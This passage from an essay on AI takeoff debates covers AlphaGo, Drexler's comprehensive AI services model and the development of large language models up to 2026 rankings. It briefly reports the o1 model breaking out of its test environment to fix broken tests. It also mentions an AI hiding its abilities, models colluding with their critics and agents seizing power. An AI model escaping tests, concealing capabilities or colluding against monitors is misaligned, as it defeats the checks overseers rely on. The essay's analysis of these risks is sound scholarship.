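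AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search. The policy network assigned a probability to each legal move, and the value network estimated who was winning. Monte Carlo tree search, a method that Go programmers had used since 2006, then explored possible continuations, focusing on moves that the networks rated highly. DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it through games against versions of itself.

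AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, started from the rules alone. It began with random moves, played itself, and learned from the results.

| | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of the main paper | 20 | 17 |
| Starting material | About 30 million positions from human games | The rules of Go |
| Design | Separate policy and value networks | One network for both jobs |
| Training time | Several months, for the version that played Lee | Three days |
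| Match results | 5–0 against Fan, 4–1 against Lee | 100–0 against the version that beat Lee |

Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo's success as the kind of event that Hanson had said was unlikely. In a 2016 post that Tomasik quotes at length, he argued that DeepMind had started over instead of building on the details of earlier Go programs or buying modules from the companies that sold them, because its "big insight let them leapfrog over all the detail work". AlphaGo Zero strengthened his case. MIRI emphasised that it surpassed centuries of human Go knowledge in three days, with a simpler architecture and without training on human games.

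Hanson granted part of this in the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, where he called AlphaGo "a lump" that looked out of line if you expected equal progress from every team at all times. But he thought computer science had produced similar lumps for 70 years. He added that experienced researchers could list the assumptions that had simplified the problem. People in the 1960s had also expected a program that could play chess to be able to do almost anything.

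Tomasik described some of the ways Go is simpler than the real world. A Go program deals only with a 19-by-19 grid and chooses among at most a few hundred moves. By comparison, there are more possible strings of fewer than 50 letters than atoms in the universe. He thought a system for such a simple setting had little need for outside help, whereas one that dealt with the real world would need things like Google's search engine, which no small project could reproduce.

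Go's rules provide a perfect simulator and a clear winner, and this simplification probably matters more than the limited number of moves, since Go itself has far more possible positions than there are atoms in the observable universe. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games against itself, with every result scored correctly. Nobody can practise running a company or curing a disease that way. But computers can also check answers in mathematics and much of programming, so Go is less exceptional than the critics suggested.

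DeepMind also relied on outsiders more than Yudkowsky's account suggests. It used tree search, standard neural network methods and Google's specialised chips. It threw away its competitors' code, but two of its leading researchers, David Silver and Aja Huang, had worked on computer Go for years before they joined, and Huang had written a tournament-winning program.

The three-day figure is also a little misleading. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in that time, spending about 0.4 seconds on each move. At 200 moves a game, that is roughly 12 years of play, so about 1,500 games must have been running at once. A small team could come up with the idea, but it needed a very large company's computers to carry it out so quickly.

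DeepMind then published the method, and others soon copied it. Within weeks of the paper, volunteers started Leela Zero, an open-source version that they trained on their own computers. In 2018 Facebook released a program of the same kind that beat several professionals. AlphaGo supports Yudkowsky's view that a general learning method can be powerful, at least in a closed world, and Hanson's view that such a method spreads easily, though that spread depended on DeepMind's decision to publish.

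### The Atari games

DeepMind had earlier built a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. In 2015 the company reported results for 49 games, using the same architecture and settings for each. The program reached at least three-quarters of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had needed a different company, or a different group of experts, for each game.

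Tomasik agreed that a new general tool sometimes makes many specialised ones obsolete at once. But he doubted that Atari was a fair comparison, because hardly anyone had tried to write strong programs for most of these games. DeepMind's program played *Ms. Pac-Man* worse than a person did, and in 2017 Microsoft researchers beat the game by focusing on it alone. Their system divided the work among more than 150 small agents, most of them responsible for a single item such as one pellet. Their success is a small piece of evidence for combining many parts.

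DeepMind's program did even worse on *Montezuma's Revenge*, scoring zero. The player must complete a long series of steps before earning any points, so a program that learns from its score has almost nothing to learn from. Researchers later did better by rewarding curiosity, giving programs extra points for reaching unfamiliar situations. Tomasik took this as an example of progress by small adjustments.

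In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on every game in an expanded set of 57. Yudkowsky could fairly say that one general design had won in the end, though the critics could fairly reply that it had taken five years of accumulated improvements, many of them published by other groups. DeepMind's 2015 program was one design in the sense that it used the same method for every game, but it trained a separate network from scratch for each one, so nothing learned in one game carried over to the next.

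### The exchange of 2021

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued in 2021 about whether AI progress would be sudden or gradual, partly in a long online chat that Astral Codex Ten later summarised. Yudkowsky repeatedly cited AlphaGo as an example of sudden progress. Christiano replied that progress would have been gradual if more people had been interested in AI and had worked on the intermediate steps. Few people had much money at stake in Go programs, he argued, so one well-funded team could easily get far ahead. If investors put trillions of dollars into AI, he expected far fewer sudden jumps like AlphaGo.

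He answered the comparison between humans and chimpanzees similarly. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it may have left easy improvements unmade. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department, and whose sales will leap when someone notices. AI companies, by contrast, are looking for every improvement that makes their products more useful.

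This is a good reply to both examples, but it assumes that companies know where to look. Yudkowsky compared the first transformative AI to the first aeroplane that flew, which wasn't just a larger version of one that couldn't fly. Money helps produce the intermediate steps when investors can see the path, but it does less when the next large gain comes from an idea that most of them consider unpromising.

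Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about self-improvement. Christiano argued that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky accepted the order but said the interval might be five days rather than five years. He again used the example of a nuclear pile, which behaves very differently at a multiplication factor of 0.999 than at 1.001. Astral Codex Ten sided with Christiano because early coding assistants were already making AI research slightly faster. Yudkowsky's sudden takeoff would then require a long period in which better assistants hardly helped, followed by an assistant that could do everything.

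Yudkowsky's other reasons concerned what outsiders could see. Regulators might keep useful AI off the market for years, so economic statistics would barely change. An AI might also hide its abilities until it was strong enough to act on them. Either could make gradual improvement look sudden, though neither makes one project more likely to pull ahead of others in the same position.

Part of the argument was about what to measure. The essayist Gwern Branwen pointed out that standard scores for predicting text improved smoothly, but nobody could tell from them when a language model would become able to do something new. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it:

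| Errors per step | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|
| 4% | 2% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 61% |

The error rate halves with each row, an advance of about the size Tomasik considered groundbreaking but ordinary. Yet the program goes from almost useless to fairly useful in three steps. Christiano replied that he was happy to predict gradual change in whatever Yudkowsky cared about, including jobs and revenue, if Yudkowsky would name it.

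Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on, because both expected fairly steady progress until shortly before the end. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Christiano put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. In July 2025, systems from both OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard. Someone who had trusted both men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. The result is weaker evidence for a local takeoff, since two rival companies achieved it within days of each other.

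### Smooth progress with one firm ahead

Christiano's prediction was about total world output, which can hide large changes in its parts. If one AI company accounted for 0.1% of world output and grew tenfold in a year while everything else stayed the same, world output would rise by only 0.9%, less than in a normal year. Grace suspected, though she wasn't certain, that narrow trends are generally jumpier than broad ones, so that the top speed of Volkswagens would jump more than the top speed of all cars. AlphaGo's effect on Go and its negligible effect on the economy fit this pattern.

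A smooth record of progress is good evidence that nobody has made an enormous leap, but it doesn't show who is in front. The rating of the world's best chess program would rise just as smoothly whether one company always owned it or ten companies took turns.

Competition tends to make products improve in small steps, because companies have a reason to sell anything slightly better. But it closes the gap between the leader and the runner-up only if the runner-up can afford to compete and can learn what the leader has done. If staying at the frontier requires enormous computers and private data, a company that has them might lead for years without a dramatic breakthrough.

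Google's search engine did roughly this. Its early success came from PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links that point to them. Tomasik notes that most of its later improvements were small and gradual, and that its huge number of users gave it examples of even the most obscure searches and misspellings. Google kept its lead for decades and became very powerful, but it didn't take over the rest of the software industry.

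## Drexler's model of general intelligence as many services, 2019 to 2023

Chollet and Tomasik expected AI to improve more slowly than Bostrom did. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thought progress could become extremely fast but didn't expect it to come from one machine improving itself. He worked in the office next to Bostrom's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and shared his argument as a series of online documents before collecting them in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019).

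Drexler called his model Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. In this model, general intelligence is a property of a large collection of AI systems that each do a particular job. Together they cover nearly every kind of mental work, and some of them build new AI systems.

### What counts as a service

A service is a task a system performs for a client. The client may be a person or another program, as when the vision system in a self-driving car locates the road for the steering system. Complex services use simpler ones, much as a building contractor hires electricians.

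Drexler expected practical tasks to be limited in scope, duration and resource use. These limits matter because Bostrom had argued that a wide range of goals would give an AI reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. Minsky had made a similar point in conversation around 1990, saying that a program trying to play the best possible game of chess could turn everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Drexler replied that such strategies help only with goals that concern the long-term future. A program that has to translate one sentence quickly and with few resources gains nothing from them, and training that penalises wasted computation should eliminate them. He compared this to the trade-off between speed and passenger capacity that separates racing cars from buses.

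A limited task can require broad knowledge. A very good translation system would have to know a great deal about chemistry, history, sport and human motives, even though it would only translate text from one language into another.

Drexler defined general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new abilities, which allowed him to count many limited services together as generally intelligent. Just as a person who doesn't know Portuguese can learn it, a collection of services that lacks a Portuguese translator can build one. He meant "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" to cover as much as "general" does in AGI.

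A system made of many services still has to find the right one for each task. Drexler suggested a technique already common in machine learning, which represents each item as a long list of numbers so that similar items get similar lists. If tasks and services both had such lists, a program could look up the services closest to a new task. The Chinese retailer Alibaba was already recommending products this way from a catalogue of billions. If no service was close enough, the request would go to the services that build new ones.

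### From a request to a tested translator

Suppose a hospital wants to give patients their discharge instructions in Vietnamese, and no existing translator is reliable enough with drug names and doses. Drexler describes the stages of development in general terms. For the hospital, they might go like this:

1. A conversational service asks the staff what they need. It uses a model of what people approve and disapprove of, learned from large amounts of text, to raise concerns they may have left out, such as what to do with an ambiguous sentence.
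2. A design service turns the answers into a specification and picks components from a shared library. It might combine a general translation network with one that knows medical vocabulary.
3. A training service produces several candidate translators and scores them on accuracy and on how much computation they use.
4. Independent testing services try to make the candidates fail.
5. The staff choose a version, which goes into use as a fixed program. It learns nothing from the translating it does.
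6. Corrections from every hospital that uses the translator go back to the development services, which train and test a better version to replace it.

The translator never changes itself. Drexler thought people overlook this arrangement because humans learn and use their skills with the same brain. But an expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories would still be an expert, and separating learning from competence has advantages for machines. A thousand self-driving cars that pool their experience encounter rare events a thousand times as fast as one car does, and developers can test each update before any car receives it.

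### How services could cause an intelligence explosion

The hospital's translator wouldn't speed up AI research. The feedback comes from earlier in the chain, where researchers look for better network designs and training methods. Drexler gave a short argument that AI would take over these tasks too:

1. Advances in AI will allow people to automate all human tasks, a little at a time.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
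3. Advances in AI will therefore allow people to automate all of AI research.

In the first step, Drexler assumes most of what a sceptic would deny. But he was mainly addressing people who worry about superintelligence, and they already accept that step.

By 2017 researchers had programs that searched for better network designs and others that discovered new training rules. People still had to define what these programs searched through, and Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. But partial automation would still let researchers test their ideas much faster. A better training method would improve both products like the translator and the programs that look for training methods. Repeated often enough, this is a form of recursive self-improvement in which a field's whole set of tools improves.

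Automating research gradually could still lead to a sudden jump in its speed. Suppose a round of research consists of ten tasks that each take a month, done one after another, and that an automated task takes almost no time. Automating five of them cuts the round to five months, which doubles the speed of research. Automating four more cuts it to one month, which is ten times the original speed. After the tenth is automated, only the speed of the computers and experiments limits the pace. Chollet's argument about bottlenecks uses the same arithmetic.

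Drexler thought people could supervise even very fast research without slowing it down. Basic research produces algorithms and components that don't act on the world directly, so people could set its goals, monitor it from outside, and focus on the applications. But research and applications aren't fully separate, because programs that do AI research need large computers and permission to run code on them, which gives them ways to affect the world.

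### Where the model departs from seed AI

Drexler thought that putting all the self-improvement inside one system, as in the seed AI plan, made the problem needlessly harder. Such a system would have to do everything that a research field does, from inventing algorithms to testing products, and putting these tasks inside one program doesn't make any of them simpler. He also pointed out that a system able to improve itself could improve other systems too, so its developers could use it for ordinary research and would have little reason to keep the whole process inside one system.

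| | Seed AI | AI services |
|---|---|---|
| What improves in each round | One system's own design | Methods, components and development tools |
| Where the work happens | Inside that system, once its programmers have got it started | In many systems with different research tasks, alongside people |
| What clients use | The system that is improving itself | Fixed products, which developers replace with better versions |
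| Role of general agents | They drive the explosion | They are an optional product of it |

An agent here is a system, such as a self-driving car, that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. Drexler did not object to agents, and he expected people to want many kinds. He claimed that AI research can produce them without needing a general agent to run the research.

Drexler's model is mainly a claim about architecture. He expected AI research to remain spread across many groups, and he found it hard to imagine one confined system more capable than the rest of the world's AI. But he also wrote that automated research was compatible with strong centralisation. If progress became very steep and depended on private tools, the leading organisation could pull far ahead. A company with its own stock of research services could therefore carry out a local takeoff without building a seed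 AI. Hanson's question about how much outsiders would gain from each improvement applies to that company just as it did to Bostrom's single project.

### Would an integrated agent do better?

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people won't be able to stay safe by building only tools, meaning AIs that compute and advise while humans approve and carry out every action. He expects agents to be more intelligent, efficient and valuable because he regards every problem as a reinforcement learning problem, in which a system learns to choose actions that bring better results. This includes choices about how to think and learn, so a system that can choose which data to study or which experiment to run next should learn faster than one that can't.

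Part of this argument doesn't apply to Drexler's model, since his services include agents. He expected AI to take direct control wherever speed is critical, as in missile defence and financial trading. He thought people would keep control of strategy, because an AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer them excellent options. That seems right for deciding whether to go to war. But a large company makes thousands of medium-sized decisions every day, and a manager who has to read the options for each one will soon slow the company down.

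The harder part of the objection is that one integrated system might beat a collection of specialised ones. Drexler doubted this because large organisations outperform individuals through specialisation, and because engineers can test and reuse separate components. He also argued that a system that learns only from its own task may miss things that are rare there but common elsewhere. Children seldom chase balls into the road but often chase them in playgrounds, so a self-driving car would benefit from a model of human behaviour that wasn't learned only from traffic.

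This is a good argument for giving the car knowledge from outside driving, but engineers can do that either by connecting the driving system to a separate system that specialises in human behaviour or by training one network on driving, playgrounds and everything else. Drexler assumed that the first would work better.

Some of Drexler's own evidence pointed towards the second. Google had trained a single network to translate between 12 pairs of languages, and it performed nearly as well as the best specialised networks despite being no larger than a network for one pair. Another Google network contained thousands of small "expert" networks and sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. The experts came to specialise in different aspects of language without anyone assigning those specialities. Drexler reasonably took this as a sign that dividing labour is natural for AI. But the division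 arose inside one system during its training, so nobody had to develop the experts separately.

### One algorithm that learns everything

Separate development might also become unnecessary if someone found a single algorithm that could learn any task. Drexler answered that the ability to learn a task is different from the ability to perform it. A gifted child may be able to become a surgeon but can't yet perform surgery. Any such algorithm would still need time, data and computing power to learn each new skill. Developers could also use it to train each service separately, so it wouldn't have to become a general agent.

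He applied the same reasoning to a much worse case, in which the only powerful AI developers are themselves opaque AI systems that nobody trusts. People could go back to earlier, harmless versions and make their successors compete to produce the most compact program that can still learn a wide range of tasks. Facts about geography, history and people take up space, so the competition should remove them. The resulting program could learn translation or spacecraft design from new data but would know too little about the world to plot against anyone.

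These answers show that a general learning algorithm wouldn't force anyone to build a general agent, but developers might still stop building services separately, because training a thousand systems wastes money if one training run produces competence at a thousand tasks. Drexler thought a single system would reach diminishing returns long before it covered the whole range of human knowledge, and found it "difficult to imagine" what generalising on that scale could mean. A month after his report came out, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, a language model that could attempt translation, summarising and question answering after learning only to predict text.

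### Someone may build the agent anyway

Drexler largely agreed with this objection. He expected people to build general agents unless someone actively prevented it, and admitted that advanced services would make this easier. But he argued that if highly capable services came first, an agent that tried to seize power would face defenders with comparable abilities. One set of AI systems could spend years inventing attacks while another designed defences, in simulations biased in favour of the attackers, and people could deploy the best defences before any dangerous agent existed.

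This depends on governments or companies paying for the defences in time and agreeing on who controls them. Drexler left most of those political questions open. It also depends on services arriving well before general agents, but companies have strong reasons not to delay building general agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, points out that AI companies are trying to build agents because users want them.

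The second reason the same page gives is that training AIs to solve harder problems tends to make them behave more like agents, whether or not anyone intends it. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This fits poorly with Drexler's account of limited tasks, because he expected training to remove activities that don't help with the task, and o1's escape did help. A narrow goal isn't enough to rule out such shortcuts, so developers also have to penalise the side effects they don't want. Drexler included such penalties in his model, but they work only to the extent that developers, or their models of human approval, identify the side effects as bad.

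### What language models changed

In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, Drexler reviewed his report almost section by section. He thought its general picture fitted the facts quite well, even though the technology was very different from what he had expected.

He had some good evidence for this. People were using language models to perform particular tasks on request, much as he had described. The models had acquired broad knowledge by predicting text, without acting in the world, so learning was even more separate from acting than in his example of self-driving cars. Developers were using language models to write training data for other models and to judge their answers, a modest form of the research feedback he had predicted. The models could also predict fairly well what people would approve of, as he had hoped.

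But Drexler had pictured specialised systems providing specialised services, and now a single model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Developers adapted it to each job with further training or just written instructions. He concluded that general ability makes specialisation easier. He also accepted that language models had significantly weakened his argument that packing many abilities into one system was needlessly complicated, though he didn't think they had refuted it. General agents now looked easier to build than he had thought, and he expected people to build them. Within weeks of OpenAI opening GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, someone had already connected it to a command line and tried to make it act on its own.

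Drexler was evaluating his own model, which is flexible enough that almost any useful AI product counts as a service. It is fairer to judge his expectations about using AI separately from those about developing it. His account of use held up well, but his account of development did much worse because the services shared a base model that already had most of the abilities they needed. His prediction of fully automated research was still untested, as he acknowledged.

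By 2023, the developers of the hospital's translator would probably have started with an existing language model, given it instructions and a list of drug names, and perhaps trained it a little further on medical text. The second and third stages, designing the system and training it, would have become a small part of the work. Finding out what the staff need, testing the translations and collecting corrections would have remained much as Drexler described them.

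The testing would have become less independent, though. Drexler had relied on critics that differed from the systems they checked, partly because he thought similar AIs would find it easier to collude. If the translator and its critic are both versions of one base model, they may also misunderstand the same phrase in the same way. Drexler answered in 2023 that further training and different instructions can make versions of a model differ. These differences may be enough to stop them from colluding, but they won't necessarily correct a mistake that both inherited from the base model.

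## What the making of large language models showed, 2017 to 2026

The single models that surprised Drexler came from work at several companies. Google published their basic design in 2017. OpenAI showed how much it improved with more computing power, DeepMind corrected OpenAI's training recipe in 2022, and from 2024 OpenAI and its rivals trained models to reason at length before answering. These are the most general AI systems anyone has built, so their history is the best available test of the 2008 arguments.

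### The transformer

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Before 2017, many of the best language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read one token at a time and carry forward a summary of fixed size. The summary gradually loses details from earlier in the text. Each step also has to wait for the previous one, so LSTMs underuse chips that can do thousands of calculations at once.

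In June 2017 eight researchers at Google published a different design, the transformer, in a paper called *Attention Is All You Need*. It works roughly like this:

1. The network turns each token into a list of numbers.
2. From each list it calculates three more, called the query, the key and the value.
3. It compares one token's query with every token's key, and converts the results into shares that add up to 100%.
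4. It averages all the values according to those shares, and adds the result to the token's own list.
5. It passes each list through a small ordinary network, then does the same again in the next layer.

In symbols, the third step and the averaging are softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key and softmax is the function that computes the shares. In Lenat's sentence about the police who feared violence, most of the share for "they" might go to "police". The network learns this from text, without anyone programming it in. During training, it can process all the tokens of a passage at the same time.

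The transformer can nearly be described on the single page that Hanson imagined in 1998 for AI's big insights, and Google also released working code. But it built on several earlier ideas. Translation researchers had introduced attention in 2014 as an addition to older networks, and two other important parts came from Microsoft and the University of Toronto. The Google team's boldest step was to remove the part of those older networks that read one token at a time.

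The transformer design specifies how a network learns, but nearly all of the network's abilities come from its training data. This design is closer to Turing's child machine than to Yudkowsky's five layers or Cyc.

### Scaling, and a mistake that spread

OpenAI's first GPT, in June 2018, was a transformer with 117 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan reported that a model's prediction error fell smoothly, following a power law, as they added parameters, data and compute. This gave a reason to keep building larger models.

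Training a transformer takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A developer with more compute therefore has to divide it between a larger model and more data. Kaplan's team recommended that N grow as the 0.73 power of compute, so 100 times as much compute meant a model 29 times as large, trained on 3.5 times as much data.

DeepMind found in March 2022 that model size and training data should grow about equally, so a hundredfold increase in compute should go to making each about ten times larger. It trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on far more text than usual, and Chinchilla beat the company's earlier model Gopher, which was four times as large and had used about the same compute. Over the previous two years, several big companies had trained models that were too large for their data, because OpenAI's published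 research had spread its mistaken emphasis on model size along with its discovery that models improve predictably with scale.

Ideas also spread as researchers moved between companies. At least four of the ten researchers who wrote Kaplan's paper left OpenAI and, in 2021, helped found Anthropic, now one of its main rivals. By 2023 all eight people who wrote the transformer paper had left Google, most of them to start companies.

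### Reasoning training

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to write a long chain of reasoning before answering. The company said it had used reinforcement learning, but it didn't publish the method and hid the raw reasoning from users.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, showed a preview of a similar model ten weeks later. In January 2025 it released the finished model, R1, with a paper on the method and with its weights, the trained parameters that anyone can download and run. The core of the method is simple:

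1. Give the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a calculation or a coding task.
2. Have it write a group of answers, for example 16.
3. Score each answer, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
4. Subtract the group's average score from each score, and divide by the standard deviation.
5. Adjust the parameters so that answers with a positive result become more likely and the others less likely.

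If four of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25, each right answer gets about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. In the purest version of the experiment, DeepSeek gave the model no worked examples of reasoning.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that R1 was 130 days behind the first publicly available proprietary model with its score. R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview. Elon Musk's company xAI and then Anthropic followed with reasoning models in February 2025, according to release dates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

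| Step | First public use | An early rival | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google, June 2017 | OpenAI's GPT, June 2018 | 12 months |
| Language model with over 150 billion parameters | OpenAI's GPT-3, May 2020 | Huawei's PanGu-α, April 2021 | 11 months |
| More data for each parameter | DeepMind's Chinchilla, March 2022 | Meta's Llama, February 2023 | 11 months |
| Reasoning training | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

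These lags are rough, because they depend on which rival you pick and what counts as the same method. But the three methods their inventors published took about a year to appear in a rival's major model, while the one OpenAI kept to itself took four months. Copying was faster despite the secrecy because by 2024 many more companies had big computers, strong base models and experienced staff, and they were watching one another closely. OpenAI's product release had also shown them the most useful fact, that the approach worked.

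OpenAI's private lead was probably longer than four months. In November 2023, the press reported on a reasoning project there called Q*, apparently a precursor to o1.

### Few insights or many?

Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements, and Yudkowsky expected it to come from a few large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that bear directly on this disagreement. The researchers started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made the training of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and they tried to find out which algorithms accounted for the gain.

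Gundlach and colleagues measured an improvement by the compute it saves. If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and the new one needs C/f, the gain is f. Earlier studies usually treated f as fixed, but Gundlach and colleagues let it vary with C, which mattered a great deal.

In the first experiment they took a small modern transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older version. One such component was the optimiser, which adjusts the parameters during training. Most components had saved less than a factor of two, and some had saved almost nothing. The improvements also overlapped, so all the changes together gave a gain of 7.9 times, while multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs, gives 21.7.

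That is far from 22,000. In the second experiment, the researchers trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and compared how quickly the error fell as compute grew. After subtracting the error that no model can remove, they found that the LSTMs' error fell as C^−0.067 and the transformers' as C^−0.093. This small difference compounds, so each tenfold increase in a transformer's compute multiplies its compute advantage over an LSTM by about 2.4. Older and modern transformers had nearly the same exponent, so the later refinements help by about the same factor at any size.

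Extending the curves to a typical budget for a notable model in 2023 gave these gains:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Rebalancing data against model size | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Other changes included | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | About 3,360 times | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain, which seems to clearly support Yudkowsky's view. The shares are calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply.

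The same result weakens the case for a small team, though. For a tiny training run of about 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the whole decade's algorithmic progress gave a gain of perhaps 20 times, less than the 32 times that Moore's law would give over ten years. Someone who found the transformer with only a small computer would have gained little from it and might not have noticed how important it was. Although the idea itself was nearly free, most of its value went to people who could afford to use it on a large scale.

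A steady curve of algorithmic progress is weaker evidence for many small insights than it seems, because one old insight and growing compute can also produce it. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of transformers that all use the same improved design and differ only in getting more compute every year. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers.

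These numbers are uncertain. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, about a six-thousandth of GPT-3's, and the 2023 figures assume that the curves stay straight over budgets tens of thousands of times larger than the ones tested. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25%, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times, although the two big changes still accounted for most of it. They also assumed that developers followed Kaplan's recipe and then DeepMind's, which nobody has confirmed for many models.

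Their tally leaves out much of what Hanson meant by small insights. It stops in 2023, before reasoning training, and includes no gains from better data. It also counts only efficiency gains, so it excludes tricks that keep a huge training run from crashing or let ten thousand chips work together, even though nobody could have trained GPT-4 without such tricks. The experiments support the claim that a couple of the published changes that save training compute matter far more than the rest, but not the broader claim that two insights made modern AI.

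### Compute and secret sauce

Companies that share a basic design can still have private tricks. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how much these matter, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one they had a score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and an estimate of its training compute. They then fitted an equation of this form:

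ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + remainder

Here y is the model's score. The period term captures improvements shared across the field, the company term captures advantages common to one developer's models, and the remainder is specific to the individual model. Ten times more compute adds 0.79 to the left side of the equation, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

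Compute explained 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of the period, scored 30%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last part, scored 85%. The left side of the equation rose by 2.5 between them. An almost 5,000-fold increase in compute contributed 2.9, more than the total rise. Shared progress added 0.7 and company advantages only 0.3, while GPT-4.5's inefficient use of compute, by OpenAI's standards, subtracted 1.3.

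Skill mattered much more below the frontier. Some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. Even within a single developer, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest fixed score fell fifty-fold in about two years.

These results suggest that a company couldn't have stayed ahead through private methods alone. It also needed computers, which any rival with enough money could buy. Mertens and colleagues draw the same conclusion about countries. But a company with both might stay ahead for a long time, and the study is a poor guide to how good the leaders' methods are. Its estimates put OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at around ten times the efficiency of a small developer, but the margins of error are wide enough to include no advantage.

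These findings have other limitations. OpenAI and its closest rivals rarely publish their training compute, so Mertens and colleagues relied on an outsider's estimates for many of the most important models, although leaving these out didn't change the overall pattern. They also excluded reasoning models because they had no figures for the compute such models use while answering. When they added ten of them back, compute was still the largest factor but explained less. A small model can also learn from the answers of a larger one, in which case some of its apparent efficiency comes from compute that someone else used on the larger model.

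The data also begin after both of the big changes that Gundlach and colleagues identified. By October 2022 every serious developer had the transformer and could read about Chinchilla, so neither could explain a difference between companies. The finding that compute explains most frontier performance therefore describes competition among groups that already share the best ideas. It would be a mistake to read it as evidence that ideas don't matter. (The two studies aren't fully independent either, since Neil Thompson of MIT worked on both.)

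### The race at the end of 2026

If leads depend mostly on compute, a few rich companies should stay fairly close together, and in public rankings they do. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Google took first place a day later with a model open only to selected users. Anthropic led again in November with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third with 61.

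Google shows how quickly a rich company can recover. In late September, its new model scored 53 on an earlier version of the index, 23 points above its previous model in the same class, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

The ranking of models also depends on the test. In October, six models from five companies each led at least one of the index's nine parts. One was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on its own set of tasks, but described it as bad at software engineering.

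Models with downloadable weights give some idea of how far everyone else is behind the leading developers. Raschka found that on 3 December 2026 the best of these models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a proprietary model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, or six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the proprietary one. Its earlier estimate, for 2023 to 2025, was three months.

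Open models' lag behind proprietary ones looks longer on tests that developers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones. When Artificial Analysis moved to an index built mostly on private tests, the gap between the best proprietary model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models tune them harder to the public tests. On cyber capabilities, Barry puts the lag at 6 to 7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of 4 to 7 months.

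All these estimates compare models that the public can use or at least test. Raschka and Epoch AI both warn that the leading companies may have better ones that they have not released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. It announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released the full version the following April. A rival that matched o3 on its release day would have had a measured lag of zero, although OpenAI had reached that level by December. The estimates would be least reliable in a local takeoff, when they would matter most, because the leader would have even more reason to hold back its best system.

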